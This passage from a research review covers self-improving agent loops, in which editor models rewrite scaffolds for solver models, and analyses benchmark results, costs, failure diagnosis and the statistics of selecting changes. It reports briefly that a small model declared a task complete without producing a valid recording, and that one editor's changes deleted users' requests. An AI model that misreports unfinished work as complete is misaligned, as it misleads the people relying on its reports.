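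The benchmark may exaggerate the differences somewhat. Huang and colleagues chose the tasks by running 2,329 candidates with 12 trial scaffolds and favoring those on which better scaffolds scored higher. This makes gains easier to detect, but also larger than they would be on an ordinary sample of tasks. Four models wrote the trial scaffolds, and three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, later took the top three places. The selection may therefore have favored tasks that respond to the kinds of changes these models tend to make.

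### Cost and early peaks

The editors had the same limits on tests and time, but their costs differed widely. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500 in editor calls. GLM-5.2 achieved 83% of Sol's gain for less than $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved 57% for less than $1. The strongest editors achieved the largest gains per test, but the cheaper ones achieved far more per dollar of editor calls. These figures exclude the cost of running the solver on the visible tasks, which would make up most of the total cost for anyone who tried to match Sol by running DeepSeek hundreds of times.

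Many editors found their best version early and then made it worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 46.5 on the visible tasks at its third test, but submitted its fifteenth version, which scored 42.6. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 at its tenth test. It later added a faulty answer checker that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. After repairs brought the score back to 45.4, it attributed most of the remaining drop to noise and submitted that version with two tests unused. Kimi K2.7 Code did return to its best version, which scored 45.9, but only after seven more tests of small variations that didn't help.

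The final scores therefore reflect both how well a model edits and how well it decides which version to keep. Of these three editors, Qwen3.6-27B's best version scored highest by about 3 points, but almost all of that lead was gone in the final scores. Huang and colleagues also report the best visible score so far, averaged over all 20 tests, which isn't lowered when an editor submits the wrong version. On this measure Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 move ahead of Sol because they improved sooner, but the order of the other six stays the same. Some editors lost several points by choosing the wrong version at the end, but those losses don't explain the ranking.

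Extra rounds could still be useful despite the early peaks. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max both scored higher on held-out tasks with a budget of 20 tests than with 15 or 10.

### Diagnosing a failure and coding the fix

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an editor's ability to work out why an agent failed matters more than its ability to write code. Their system keeps a growing archive of agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but gives the editor more evidence. An agent usually compares its attempts at two different tasks to look for a recurring weakness, or compares its attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the archive, instead of reading the log of one failed task.

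This extra evidence made a large difference when the model and the number of tests and edits were kept the same. With Qwen3.6-35B on 60 Polyglot tasks, an earlier system that shows the editor one log at a time raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, while the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%. Each result comes from a single run.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat the experiment on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, a larger model specialized for coding.

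| Model | Before | After, one log at a time | After, Mendel Gödel Machine | Headroom closed by the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 33.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 32% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bigger coding model doesn't always lead to better self-improvement. They attribute the difference to Qwen3.6-35B's stronger reasoning. It scores 86.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 74.5% for the coding model, and it leads by 20 points on one competition mathematics test. They argue that a model must infer what went wrong before it writes an edit, and that a model can write valid code that fixes the wrong thing.

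The argument is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. As in STOP, the same model fills both roles. In points, the two models' gains in the Mendel Gödel Machine differ by only one task out of 60, and with one log at a time the coding model gained more. Qwen3.6-35B closed a larger share of its headroom, but it also solved twice as many tasks as the coding model before any edits. If strength means task performance rather than parameter count, Qwen3.6-35B was the stronger model from the start, and its result is what one would expect if stronger models do better in these loops.

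The paper's mathematical model makes the distinction between diagnosis and coding clearer. It treats an agent as a set of parts, some of them faulty, and assumes that a task fails if any part it needs is faulty. The probability that an edit fixes a fault is

p = s × (share of the suspected parts that are faulty)

where s is the probability that the editor repairs a faulty part once it has picked the right one. Suppose an agent has 100 parts, each task needs five, and one of the five is faulty. An editor that sees a single failure has five suspects, so p = s/5. If a second task fails because of the same fault, the editor can limit its suspects to the parts that both tasks need. On average there are

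1 + (5 − 1)² / (100 − 1) ≈ 1.16

of these, which makes p at least 0.86s. With s = 0.8, the second failure raises the chance of a fix from 16% to about 69%. Perfect coding skill, with s = 1, would raise it from 16% to only 20%.

Real scaffolds don't divide so neatly into parts. The calculation also assumes that the editor can tell which parts the two tasks share, a diagnostic skill that probably varies between models. Still, the calculation shows how a model that codes well could gain little from coding even better if it keeps fixing the wrong thing.

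Xu's experiments include a case of bad diagnosis. Four models each started with a 49-line scaffold and rewrote it over five rounds, acting as both editor and solver. The loop accepted any version that ran, without checking whether its score had improved. On held-out tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 gained about 5 points, GLM-5.3-Flash gained about 2, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of Sol, lost 9.2.

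Luna added code to shorten the conversation history on long tasks. The code could delete information that the solver still needed, so the solver kept inspecting the same things again and its runs grew longer. The code worked as designed, but Luna mistook the repeated inspections for pointless repetition and cut the history further. Over three more rounds, it reduced the text kept after shortening from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In tasks that involved a user, the deleted text included the user's requests, and the share of all runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

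Stronger models can write harmful changes too. Sol's scaffold also deleted customers' requests on a banking benchmark, although it did much less damage. Evo-Bench (Huang et al.) criticizes Sol for reacting to overall scores instead of tracing failures to their causes.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion when adapting scaffolds for small solvers. More tests and more rounds helped only when the editor could propose good changes, and editors did better with detailed records of failures than with heavily summarized ones. But access to the records is not enough. Huang and colleagues closely examined the runs of three Evo-Bench editors. Kimi opened the raw logs and files 52 times, Qwen3.6-27B 16 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro four times, yet Kimi had the lowest final score of the three.

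### Why the two large comparisons disagree

The most likely explanation is that the two experiments gave editors different jobs. This is an inference, since no one has run both jobs with the same models and tasks. Lin and colleagues packaged the logs for the editor and mostly asked for written advice. Once a model can write sensible advice, a better one may have little to add. In Evo-Bench, the editor had to decide which logs to read, design and write missing tools, and avoid breaking a growing program over many hours, so a weak editor had more ways to fall behind.

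Both studies give this explanation some support. In Evo-Bench, the editors differed most on search, where the starting scaffold lacked basic components, and little on office work, where the obstacles were more specialized. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the two strongest Claude models took the top two places only on MCP-Atlas, the one benchmark where editors could change more than skills. This second pattern rests on differences of a few points, so it is only suggestive.

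The starting scaffold probably matters as much as the freedom to edit. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a search that started from an established scaffold called Terminus 2 and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same solver as in Evo-Bench. Before any edits, the solver completed 70.8% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs. The best of ten edited versions also scored 70.8%, and the others scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. If none of the available changes would raise the score, a better editor can only limit how much it falls.

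*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents edit the full program around a fixed solver, but the agents mostly changed prompts. An experiment that allows large changes can therefore end up comparing agents on small ones.

Some of the disagreement is probably also due to differences in measurement. Lin and colleagues' running score and their averaging over solvers both narrow the gaps between editors, while Evo-Bench's choice of tasks widens them. But even if the running score halved every difference, the largest gap between editors without it would be only about 6 points, compared with 10 in Evo-Bench, and the editors' ranking would still have little to do with their strength.

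### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use one solver with plenty of room to improve and vary three things independently: the strength of the editor, the starting scaffold (bare or mature), and how much the editor can change (skills only or the whole program). Ideally the editors would come from a single model family, so that they differed more in strength than in style. A fixed rule would determine which version to submit, so that the editor's judgment of its own versions didn't affect the result, and every submitted version would run on the same held-out tasks.

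The experiment would also need repeated runs. If the standard deviation between runs of the same editor is 2 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two editors with 80% probability takes about seven runs of each. At Evo-Bench prices, seven runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $3,500 for the editor alone, and each combination of starting scaffold and editing freedom would need its own seven runs.

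General strength and editing skill may also diverge, and training offers a way to test this. *Evo²* (2026) keeps a Qwen3.8-27B solver fixed and uses the same model as editor, either untrained or fine-tuned for editing. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains the editor and solver together, then tests scaffold programs from different stages of training with the same solver. With the solver from later in training, the initial program scored 92.5% and a later one scored 96.5%. If training on editing alone can produce gains like this, a model's scores on ordinary tasks will not reliably predict how well it edits.

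Tests that start from a mature scaffold are the most informative about the future of these loops. If stronger editors make better changes than weaker ones only when starting from a bare scaffold, their advantage lies in building things that good scaffolds already have, and it will shrink as starting scaffolds improve. If they also make better changes when starting from a mature scaffold, better models can keep finding improvements after the obvious ones are gone.

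## Whether stronger models gain more from an improved scaffold

A stronger solver should use a new tool or a written procedure more reliably, but it will also have fewer failures that the addition could fix. As a rough model,

gain = (share of tasks that fail for lack of the addition) × (chance that the solver uses it correctly)

Suppose the first factor is 80% for a weak solver, 40% for a middling one and 10% for a strong one, and the second factor is 5%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two gives gains of 4, 20 and 9 percentage points, so the middling solver gains most. On tasks too hard for all three solvers, the first factor is high for each of them, and the strong solver gains most. Experiments that vary the solver have produced both patterns.

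### Middling solvers gain most on bug fixing

Lin and colleagues ran their loop with six solvers, pairing each with three editors: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. For each solver they report the largest of the three gains. The table gives those gains, in points, for the two larger benchmarks. The headroom figures are based on their scores, with 100% as the maximum.

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified, before | Gain | Headroom closed | MCP-Atlas, before | Gain | Headroom closed |
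|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 24.3% | 25.0% | 4.3 | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 21.4% | 28.0% | 7.0 | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 7.1% | 42.4% | 3.6 | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 10.4% | 54.0% | 3.2 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 10.1% | 61.0% | 3.6 | 9.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B almost doubled its score, while none of the Claude models gained as much as 3 points. Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling, since these models already pass most of the tasks. The ceiling explains part of the difference. Qwen3-235B gained more than seven times as many points as Opus, but only 2.4 times as much when gains are measured as a share of the points each model had left to gain. By that measure, the middling models still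 improved much more than the weakest and strongest ones.

The hump would disappear if the best reachable score were 82.5% instead of 100%, because Qwen3-235B and Opus 4.6 would then each have closed 31% of the gap. Faulty tasks probably don't lower the limit that far, since Zhang and colleagues describe SWE-bench Verified as a human-filtered set in which every task is solvable. But Opus 4.6 may be unable to solve some of those tasks with any scaffold, and no one has measured the highest score it could reach with the right one.

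On MCP-Atlas, GPT-OSS-120B gained about twice as many points as Opus, but the two models closed almost equal shares of their headroom, so the ceiling explains nearly all of Opus's smaller gain.

Reporting the largest of three gains also inflates the figures. If three editors are equally good and their results differ only by chance, the best result will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their mean. With 500 tasks, chance can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points, so the inflation could reach 1.9 points. Haiku's result on SWE-bench Verified looks inflated in this way, since its score rose by 2.4 points with one editor and fell by 1.0 and 0.6 with the others.

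Averaging each solver's gains over the three editors gives a fairer comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength models still gain most. Qwen3-235B closed 22.6% of its headroom, GPT-OSS-120B 17.3%, Opus 9.3% and Qwen3-32B 4.4%. On MCP-Atlas that pattern disappears, with Opus closing 6.5%, Sonnet 5.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 5.6%. The averages could still be off, because all three gains for a solver are measured from the same starting score, and if that score was low by chance, all three would be too high.

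The shape of the hump is also uncertain. No solver had a starting score between 26% and 66% on SWE-bench Verified, so the true peak could be anywhere in that range. There is only one model at the low end, and the three at the high end all come from one company.

Haiku gained the most on SkillsBench, going from 5.8% to 20.9% with its best editor and gaining at least 9 points with each of the others. Qwen3-235B, which gained the most on SWE-bench Verified, gained 1.1 points on SkillsBench with one editor (one task out of 86) and lost 1.2 points with each of the other two. Its large gain on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't reflect a general ability to use scaffolds. That gain hardly depended on which model wrote the skills, so it more likely came from simple advice that removed a common failure the Claude models didn't have.

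### Why the weakest solvers gain little

Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve on SWE-bench Verified but improved very little. To find out why, Lin and colleagues examined runs on SkillsBench, where a solver has to load a skill before it can read its instructions. Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 45% and Opus 4.6 in 96%.

Models didn't always follow the skills they loaded. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each loaded skill into a checklist and judge, without seeing the solver's name, whether the run followed it. Qwen3-32B followed the skill in 14% of the runs where it loaded one, and Opus in 76%. Multiplying the loading and following rates gives the share of all runs in which a model did both: about 4% for Qwen3-32B, 20% for GPT-OSS-120B and 72% for Opus.

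Weak solvers also followed the guidance less closely as they worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence was 0.52 just after loading a skill, 0.22 halfway through the run and 0.13 at the end. GPT-OSS-120B's adherence fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

Two of Qwen3-32B's runs illustrate these failures. In one, it picked the right skill but put the loading request inside a message that also contained its analysis and plan. The environment accepts only one action per message, so it rejected the request and the solver never received the skill. In the other, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook, which lists several text-to-speech methods to try in turn. The first step failed because a file was missing. Qwen3-32B never tried the alternatives and declared the task complete without a valid recording.

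These weaknesses are real, but they may not explain the results on bug fixing. Lin and colleagues measured them on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus and followed them far more often than Qwen3-32B, yet it gained the least.

The usage figures also don't match the benchmark scores. Opus passed 17.7% of the runs in which it loaded a skill. Even if it had passed all the remaining runs, its overall pass rate would have been about 21%, but its reported scores are 25.6% without skills and 29% to 31% with them. The two sets of figures must come from different runs or different scoring, so they can't be used to work out how many points Opus lost to each failure.

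Skills are also an unusually demanding kind of scaffold for a weak solver, because it has to load a skill itself and then keep following it. Code in the scaffold runs without the solver having to do either. *HookEvo* (2026) evolves plugins for hooks, the points in an agent's software where extra code runs automatically. With one of these evolved scaffolds, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 95.4% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, compared with 18.4% with ReflAct, an existing prompting method.

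*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports a more extreme case from the same game. A loop called Meta-Harness raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model, by 100 points, from failing every task to completing every one. The scaffold itself probably handles most of each task in this case.

Small models can gain on bug fixing too. In the same paper, Qwen3-4B's score on SWE-bench tasks rose by 27.1 points and Qwen3-30B's by 33.3. With another of the loops tested, Qwen3-4B gained only 10.4 points. These Qwen3 models are later versions than the ones Lin and colleagues used, so the results aren't directly comparable with Qwen3-32B's gain of 4.4 points. But they are good reason to doubt that weak solvers always gain little. The type of scaffold seems to matter at least as much as model size.

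But a scaffold can't always make up for a weak model. *HookEvo* lists scores for a range of solvers inside another scaffold, Life-Harness. In ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-14B scored 83.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.1%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, every Qwen model from 14 to 72 billion parameters scored between 43% and 48%, while Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The gap between models using the same scaffold therefore depends heavily on the task. The list doesn't include scores without the scaffold, so it doesn't show which model gained most.

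### Strong solvers on harder tasks

If strong solvers gain little on SWE-bench Verified because they have few failures left to fix, they should gain more on a harder benchmark. In *Evo-Harness*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case with a loop much like that of Lin and colleagues. The two teams share several researchers. One difference is that the solver drafts lessons from its own failures, and the editor then turns those lessons into skills. The table shows results on CL-Bench, whose 1,899 tasks require a model to reason with unfamiliar material. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

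| Solver | Before | After | Gain | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.8% | 34.5% | 3.7 | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.3% | 31.1% | 3.8 | 5.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.9% | 23.9% | 1.1 | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 16.6% | 17.5% | 0.8 | 1.0% |

The strongest solvers gained the most by either measure. With this many tasks, a single score varies by only about 1 point by chance, so the Opus gains are probably real, while the Kimi and GPT-OSS gains are hard to distinguish from zero. GPT-OSS gained up to 15.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in the other study and almost nothing here, another sign that the same solver can benefit greatly on one kind of task and hardly at all on another.

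The gains were largest on procedural tasks, where Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each gained 9.8 points, Kimi gained 4.2 and GPT-OSS gained 0.8. On discovery and simulation tasks, Opus 4.6 lost 2.5 points. Written advice seems to help most when there is a method to follow, and can hinder the solver when it has to explore.

Part of the difference between solvers may come from the lessons themselves rather than how well the solvers use them, because a weak solver that misunderstands its own failures gives the editor poor material. Wei and colleagues ran a second experiment that makes this easier to judge, using two solvers and two editors on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs.

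| Solver | No skills | Opus 4.7 as editor | Sonnet 4.5 as editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.7% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% |

Opus improved with either editor, and Sonnet got slightly worse with either. Switching editors changed the scores by less than a point. The researchers also had Sonnet write skills on a separate set of training tasks and gave them to Opus. Opus's score on the test tasks rose from 68.8% to 73.4%, so the stronger solver benefited from skills it had not helped write.

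Sonnet's losses are small enough to be chance, and Opus's gains of about 5 points are only slightly larger than chance could explain. Still, on this bug-fixing benchmark the stronger solver started above 70% and gained more than the weaker one, whereas a ceiling effect would have made it gain less.

### Evo-Bench with three solvers

Huang and colleagues let the editor rewrite the whole scaffold, so their results are a useful check on the studies of written skills. They repeated their experiment with three solvers and two editors, running each pair once. The editor wrote a new scaffold for each pair.

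| Solver | Before | Gain with Qwen3.7-Max editing | Headroom closed | Gain with GLM-5.2 editing | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 14.0 | 16% | 15.3 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 11.8 | 17% | 13.8 | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 4.7 | 8% | 10.4 | 17% |

The gains in points shrink as the solver gets stronger, but the share of headroom closed stays almost flat, except for GLM-5.2 with Qwen3.7-Max as editor. Final scores still rise with solver strength, from 27.9 to 41.5 to 42.7 with one editor and from 29.2 to 43.5 to 48.4 with the other.

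The exception comes from a single domain. On the general tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 73.4% with the starting scaffold and 46.9% with the one Qwen3.7-Max wrote, a loss of about 17 tasks out of 64. If that score had stayed the same, the overall gain would have been 10.0 points, close to the result with the other editor, instead of 4.7. A bad change can lower a strong solver's score more, because the solver was already succeeding at more tasks.

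The models' ranking by gain reversed between search and office tasks, which the averages don't show. With GLM-5.2 as editor, DeepSeek gained 33.7 points on search, GLM-5.2 itself gained 17.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained 13.7. On office tasks, Qwen gained 19.8 points, GLM-5.2 gained 5.0 and DeepSeek gained 0.8.

A plausible explanation is that the starting scaffold lacked different things in the two domains. It had no search tool, which all three solvers needed, and the weakest was probably the least able to use one well. For office work, a shell is enough to read and write documents, and a solver mostly needs a sensible way of working, which the two stronger models already had. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 34.0% on office tasks with its improved scaffold, still below the 38.4% and 40.2% that DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 scored with the bare one.

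These comparisons rest on single runs, and the benchmark may favor DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues chose the tasks using trial scaffolds they had developed with DeepSeek as the solver. This could have raised DeepSeek's gains relative to those of the other models, particularly on search.

### Moving a finished scaffold to another model

Most of these experiments produced a new scaffold for each solver, so a difference in gains may come from the scaffold as well as from the solver. Some researchers have instead kept a finished scaffold fixed and replaced the model inside it, though changes made for one model may not suit another. In the table, "before" is the new model's score with the original scaffold and "after" is its score with the evolved one.

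| System and its original solver | Benchmark | New solver | Before | After | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 13% |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, o3-mini | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 2% |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 2% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | 33% |
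| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | 55% |

The best evidence that a stronger model can gain more from the same scaffold comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Verified. The evolved scaffold had raised the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20.0% to 50.0%. The newer model started a point lower and finished almost 10 points higher. The original scaffold, which could only view and overwrite whole files, had masked the difference between the two models, so a low starting score is not a reliable sign of a weak model.

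o3-mini gained much less from this scaffold. That may be because it was a weaker solver, or because a scaffold developed with one Claude model suits another Claude model better.

The Polyglot results are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalize across models. With the improved scaffold, each Claude model solved only about three more tasks out of 225. The same scaffold had raised o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%, a little below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the original scaffold. The loop may therefore have added things to o3-mini's scaffold that the Claude models already did without help.

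The Mendel Gödel Machine results resemble those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek model, started slightly below DeepSeek-V4-Flash and finished above it. V4-Pro also scored higher, 70.0% to 60.0%, with a second evolved scaffold from the earlier system, which shows the editor one log at a time. Each score covers only 60 tasks, and V4-Pro started just three tasks behind. That gap may be bad luck, which would exaggerate V4-Pro's gain.

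Liu and colleagues also ran both DeepSeek models in non-thinking mode, in which they don't reason at length before answering. A scaffold that makes a model check the tests before writing code could be making up for some of that missing reasoning, so the gains might be smaller with thinking turned on, just as SICA's reasoning aids added little to o3-mini.

Liu and colleagues' highest score comes from a scaffold evolved on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the full benchmark, Qwen solved 210 of the 225 tasks with it (93.3%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 218 (96.9%). They present this as evidence that stronger models can amplify the improvements. But they give no score alongside this result for V4-Pro with the original scaffold, so its gain is unknown. The scaffold added more than 45 points if V4-Pro started near 50%, as Qwen did, but only about 7 if it started at 90%. The result does show that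 a scaffold developed with a cheaper model can work very well with a stronger one.

### Whether better models absorb the scaffold's work

Many developers expect scaffolds to matter less over time because each generation of models learns to do what scaffolds did for the previous one. For example, early agents needed prompts that told them to plan or check their work, but newer models often do both unprompted. If this happens with every useful change to a scaffold, a loop's gains will shrink as its base model improves.

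The evidence suggests that when a loop improves a model's way of working, it gives weaker models something that stronger models don't need. On office tasks, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 did better with the bare scaffold than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did with an improved one. Claude with the bare scaffold likewise did better on Polyglot than o3-mini with an improved one.

A model trained to search well still needs a search tool and access to information. In Evo-Bench, the human-built scaffolds beat the minimal one by 17.8 points. Search accounted for 14.0 of those points, office work for 2.2 and general tasks for 1.6. Search was also the domain in which the minimal scaffold lacked a basic tool.

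Adding a good search tool to a scaffold brings a large benefit, but a loop can gain it only once. A better model may then use the tool more effectively, which raises the final score but not the loop's gains in later rounds. Loops that start from a bare scaffold will therefore still show large gains even with very strong models, while loops that start from a mature one may not.

A direct test of absorption would run successive versions of one model with the same two scaffolds, one minimal and one elaborate. The closest available results are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 30.0 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 40.5. On Polyglot, the scaffold developed for o3-mini raised both models' scores by about a point.

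The CL-Bench results cover a longer sequence of three Opus models, although Wei and colleagues evolved new skills for each one. Without skills, the score rose from 27.3% with Opus 4.5 to 30.8% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 with skills scored 31.1%, so the loop raised its score about as much as two model releases did. The loop added 3.7 points to Opus 4.7, almost the same as for Opus 4.5, which suggests that the newer model had not already absorbed everything the skills provided.

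The differences between these gains are well within the noise, and three closely spaced releases can't establish a trend. But the result fits how the loop works. A fixed set of instructions becomes less useful as models stop needing it, whereas the loop writes new instructions based on the current model's mistakes, so it can keep producing gains as long as a scaffold can correct some of them.

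## Whether stronger models choose better among changes

Good editors still write some bad changes, so a loop's gains also depend on which changes it keeps. Most loops run every candidate on a set of tasks and keep the one with the highest score. This rule favors good changes as well as ones that scored well by chance, and it can make an agent worse while its recorded score goes up.

### How luck affects the choice

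Suppose an agent can pass half of all tasks of some kind, and the loop tests it on 60 of them. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. Suppose the loop then writes ten changes that have no effect. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the highest-scoring candidate will seem about 10 points better than the agent it came from. Its expected score on a fresh set of tasks is still 50%.

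Testing on more tasks shrinks this illusory gain, but slowly, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of tasks.

| Tasks per candidate | Standard error (points) | Apparent gain of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 240 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Candidates usually attempt the same tasks, which removes some of the luck. If the agent passes half of the 60 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the best of ten candidates will seem about 6 points better instead of 10.

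Picking the highest score still helps when the candidates' true pass rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the candidate that scores highest on 60 tasks will appear about 11 points better than the average candidate but actually be about 2 points better. With 600 tasks, the top scorer will appear 5.6 points better and actually be 3.8 points better.

The danger is greatest when most changes do harm, as they probably did when STOP ran on GPT-3.5. Suppose each of ten changes lowers the true pass rate from 50% to 47%, and the loop accepts the highest-scoring one if it scores above 50%. With 60 tasks per candidate, the loop will accept a harmful change more than 95% of the time. With 600 tasks, it will still do so about half the time.

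Retesting the winner on new tasks works much better. If the loop tests the ten candidates on 60 tasks each and then runs only the winner on 600 new ones, it will accept a harmful change about 6% of the time. This takes 1,200 task runs, compared with 6,000 for testing every candidate on 600 tasks. The second test is so effective because it scores only one candidate, so the loop can't pick the luckiest score. However, a short first test will often miss the best change. The risk of accepting a harmful change also adds up over many rounds. If every candidate were harmful, the loop would have an almost even chance of accepting at least one in ten rounds, even with new tasks every time.

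Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, use held-out tasks in the selection step. But accurate scores may not be enough to choose good changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits Of Self-improving Agents*, argue that a change that really improves performance can still weaken the conditions an agent needs to keep learning and generalizing reliably.

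### When outside tests do the scoring

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the model's capability. If a benchmark scores the candidates and a fixed rule picks the winner, a stronger model can supply better candidates but can't make the choice among them more accurate.

A stronger model can even make it harder to choose among changes. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error on 60 tasks is 6.5 points, or 13% of the 50 points of remaining headroom. At 90%, the standard error falls to 3.9 points, but that is 39% of the remaining 10 points. Reducing it to 13% would take 540 tasks. As the base model improves, it will therefore become harder to tell which changes help, unless the benchmark is expanded or its tasks are replaced with harder ones.

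### When a model judges its own work

The model's strength matters directly if the model has to decide which candidates are good. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this ability, but it covers self-training rather than scaffolds. In self-training, a model writes many answers to each question, rates them, and then trains on the ones it rated highly. This changes the model's weights, which a scaffold loop does not do.

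The study's central measure is the generation-verification gap, which is how much the average score rises when a judge filters the answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the judge, and J is the average true score. The judge's ratings are û_g, and w turns them into weights, for example by keeping only answers rated above a threshold. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain by checking its own work.

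In the paper's example, a model writes five answers to a question about babysitting pay, and three (60%) are right. The judge accepts three answers, of which two (66.7%) are right, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, the share of the possible improvement that the model achieves. For each question, they divide the gap by the difference between the model's average score and the best possible score, then average the results over all questions.

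They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The main tasks were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). Each model wrote 128 answers per question and rated each answer once. They compared several rating methods, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 given after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers.

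With some methods, particularly scoring after written reasoning, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the main phase of a model's training. Song and colleagues conjecture that the gap rises by a constant amount each time this computation doubles, though the amount differs between model families. This pattern is hard to confirm because most families had only three to seven model sizes. The smallest models couldn't improve by checking their own answers. For Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, among others, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method, even though they answered some questions correctly.

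The gap in points showed no such trend. An experiment that varied the writer and the judge separately helps explain why. The table gives the gap in points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, where the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring.

| Model writing the answers | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
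| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

For any given writer, a stronger judge almost always brings a larger gain. But a stronger writer makes fewer mistakes, and those it makes are harder to spot. When each model judges its own answers, the two effects largely cancel, and the gaps are 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points from the smallest model to the largest. Using a weaker judge to save money can do harm. In the bottom-left corner of the table, the smallest model's ratings made the largest model's answers worse.

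Judging helped on only some kinds of tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 6.5% with the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41.5% with the largest, but judging added less than 1 point at every size. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from judging, while the 72B model went from 8.8% to 25.8%. Checking a sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, but it still takes some reasoning, and Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen little sudoku checking in training. As with STOP, models seem to need a minimum level of ability before they benefit, and that level depends on the task.

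Repeating the process didn't help for long. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected rare correct answers.

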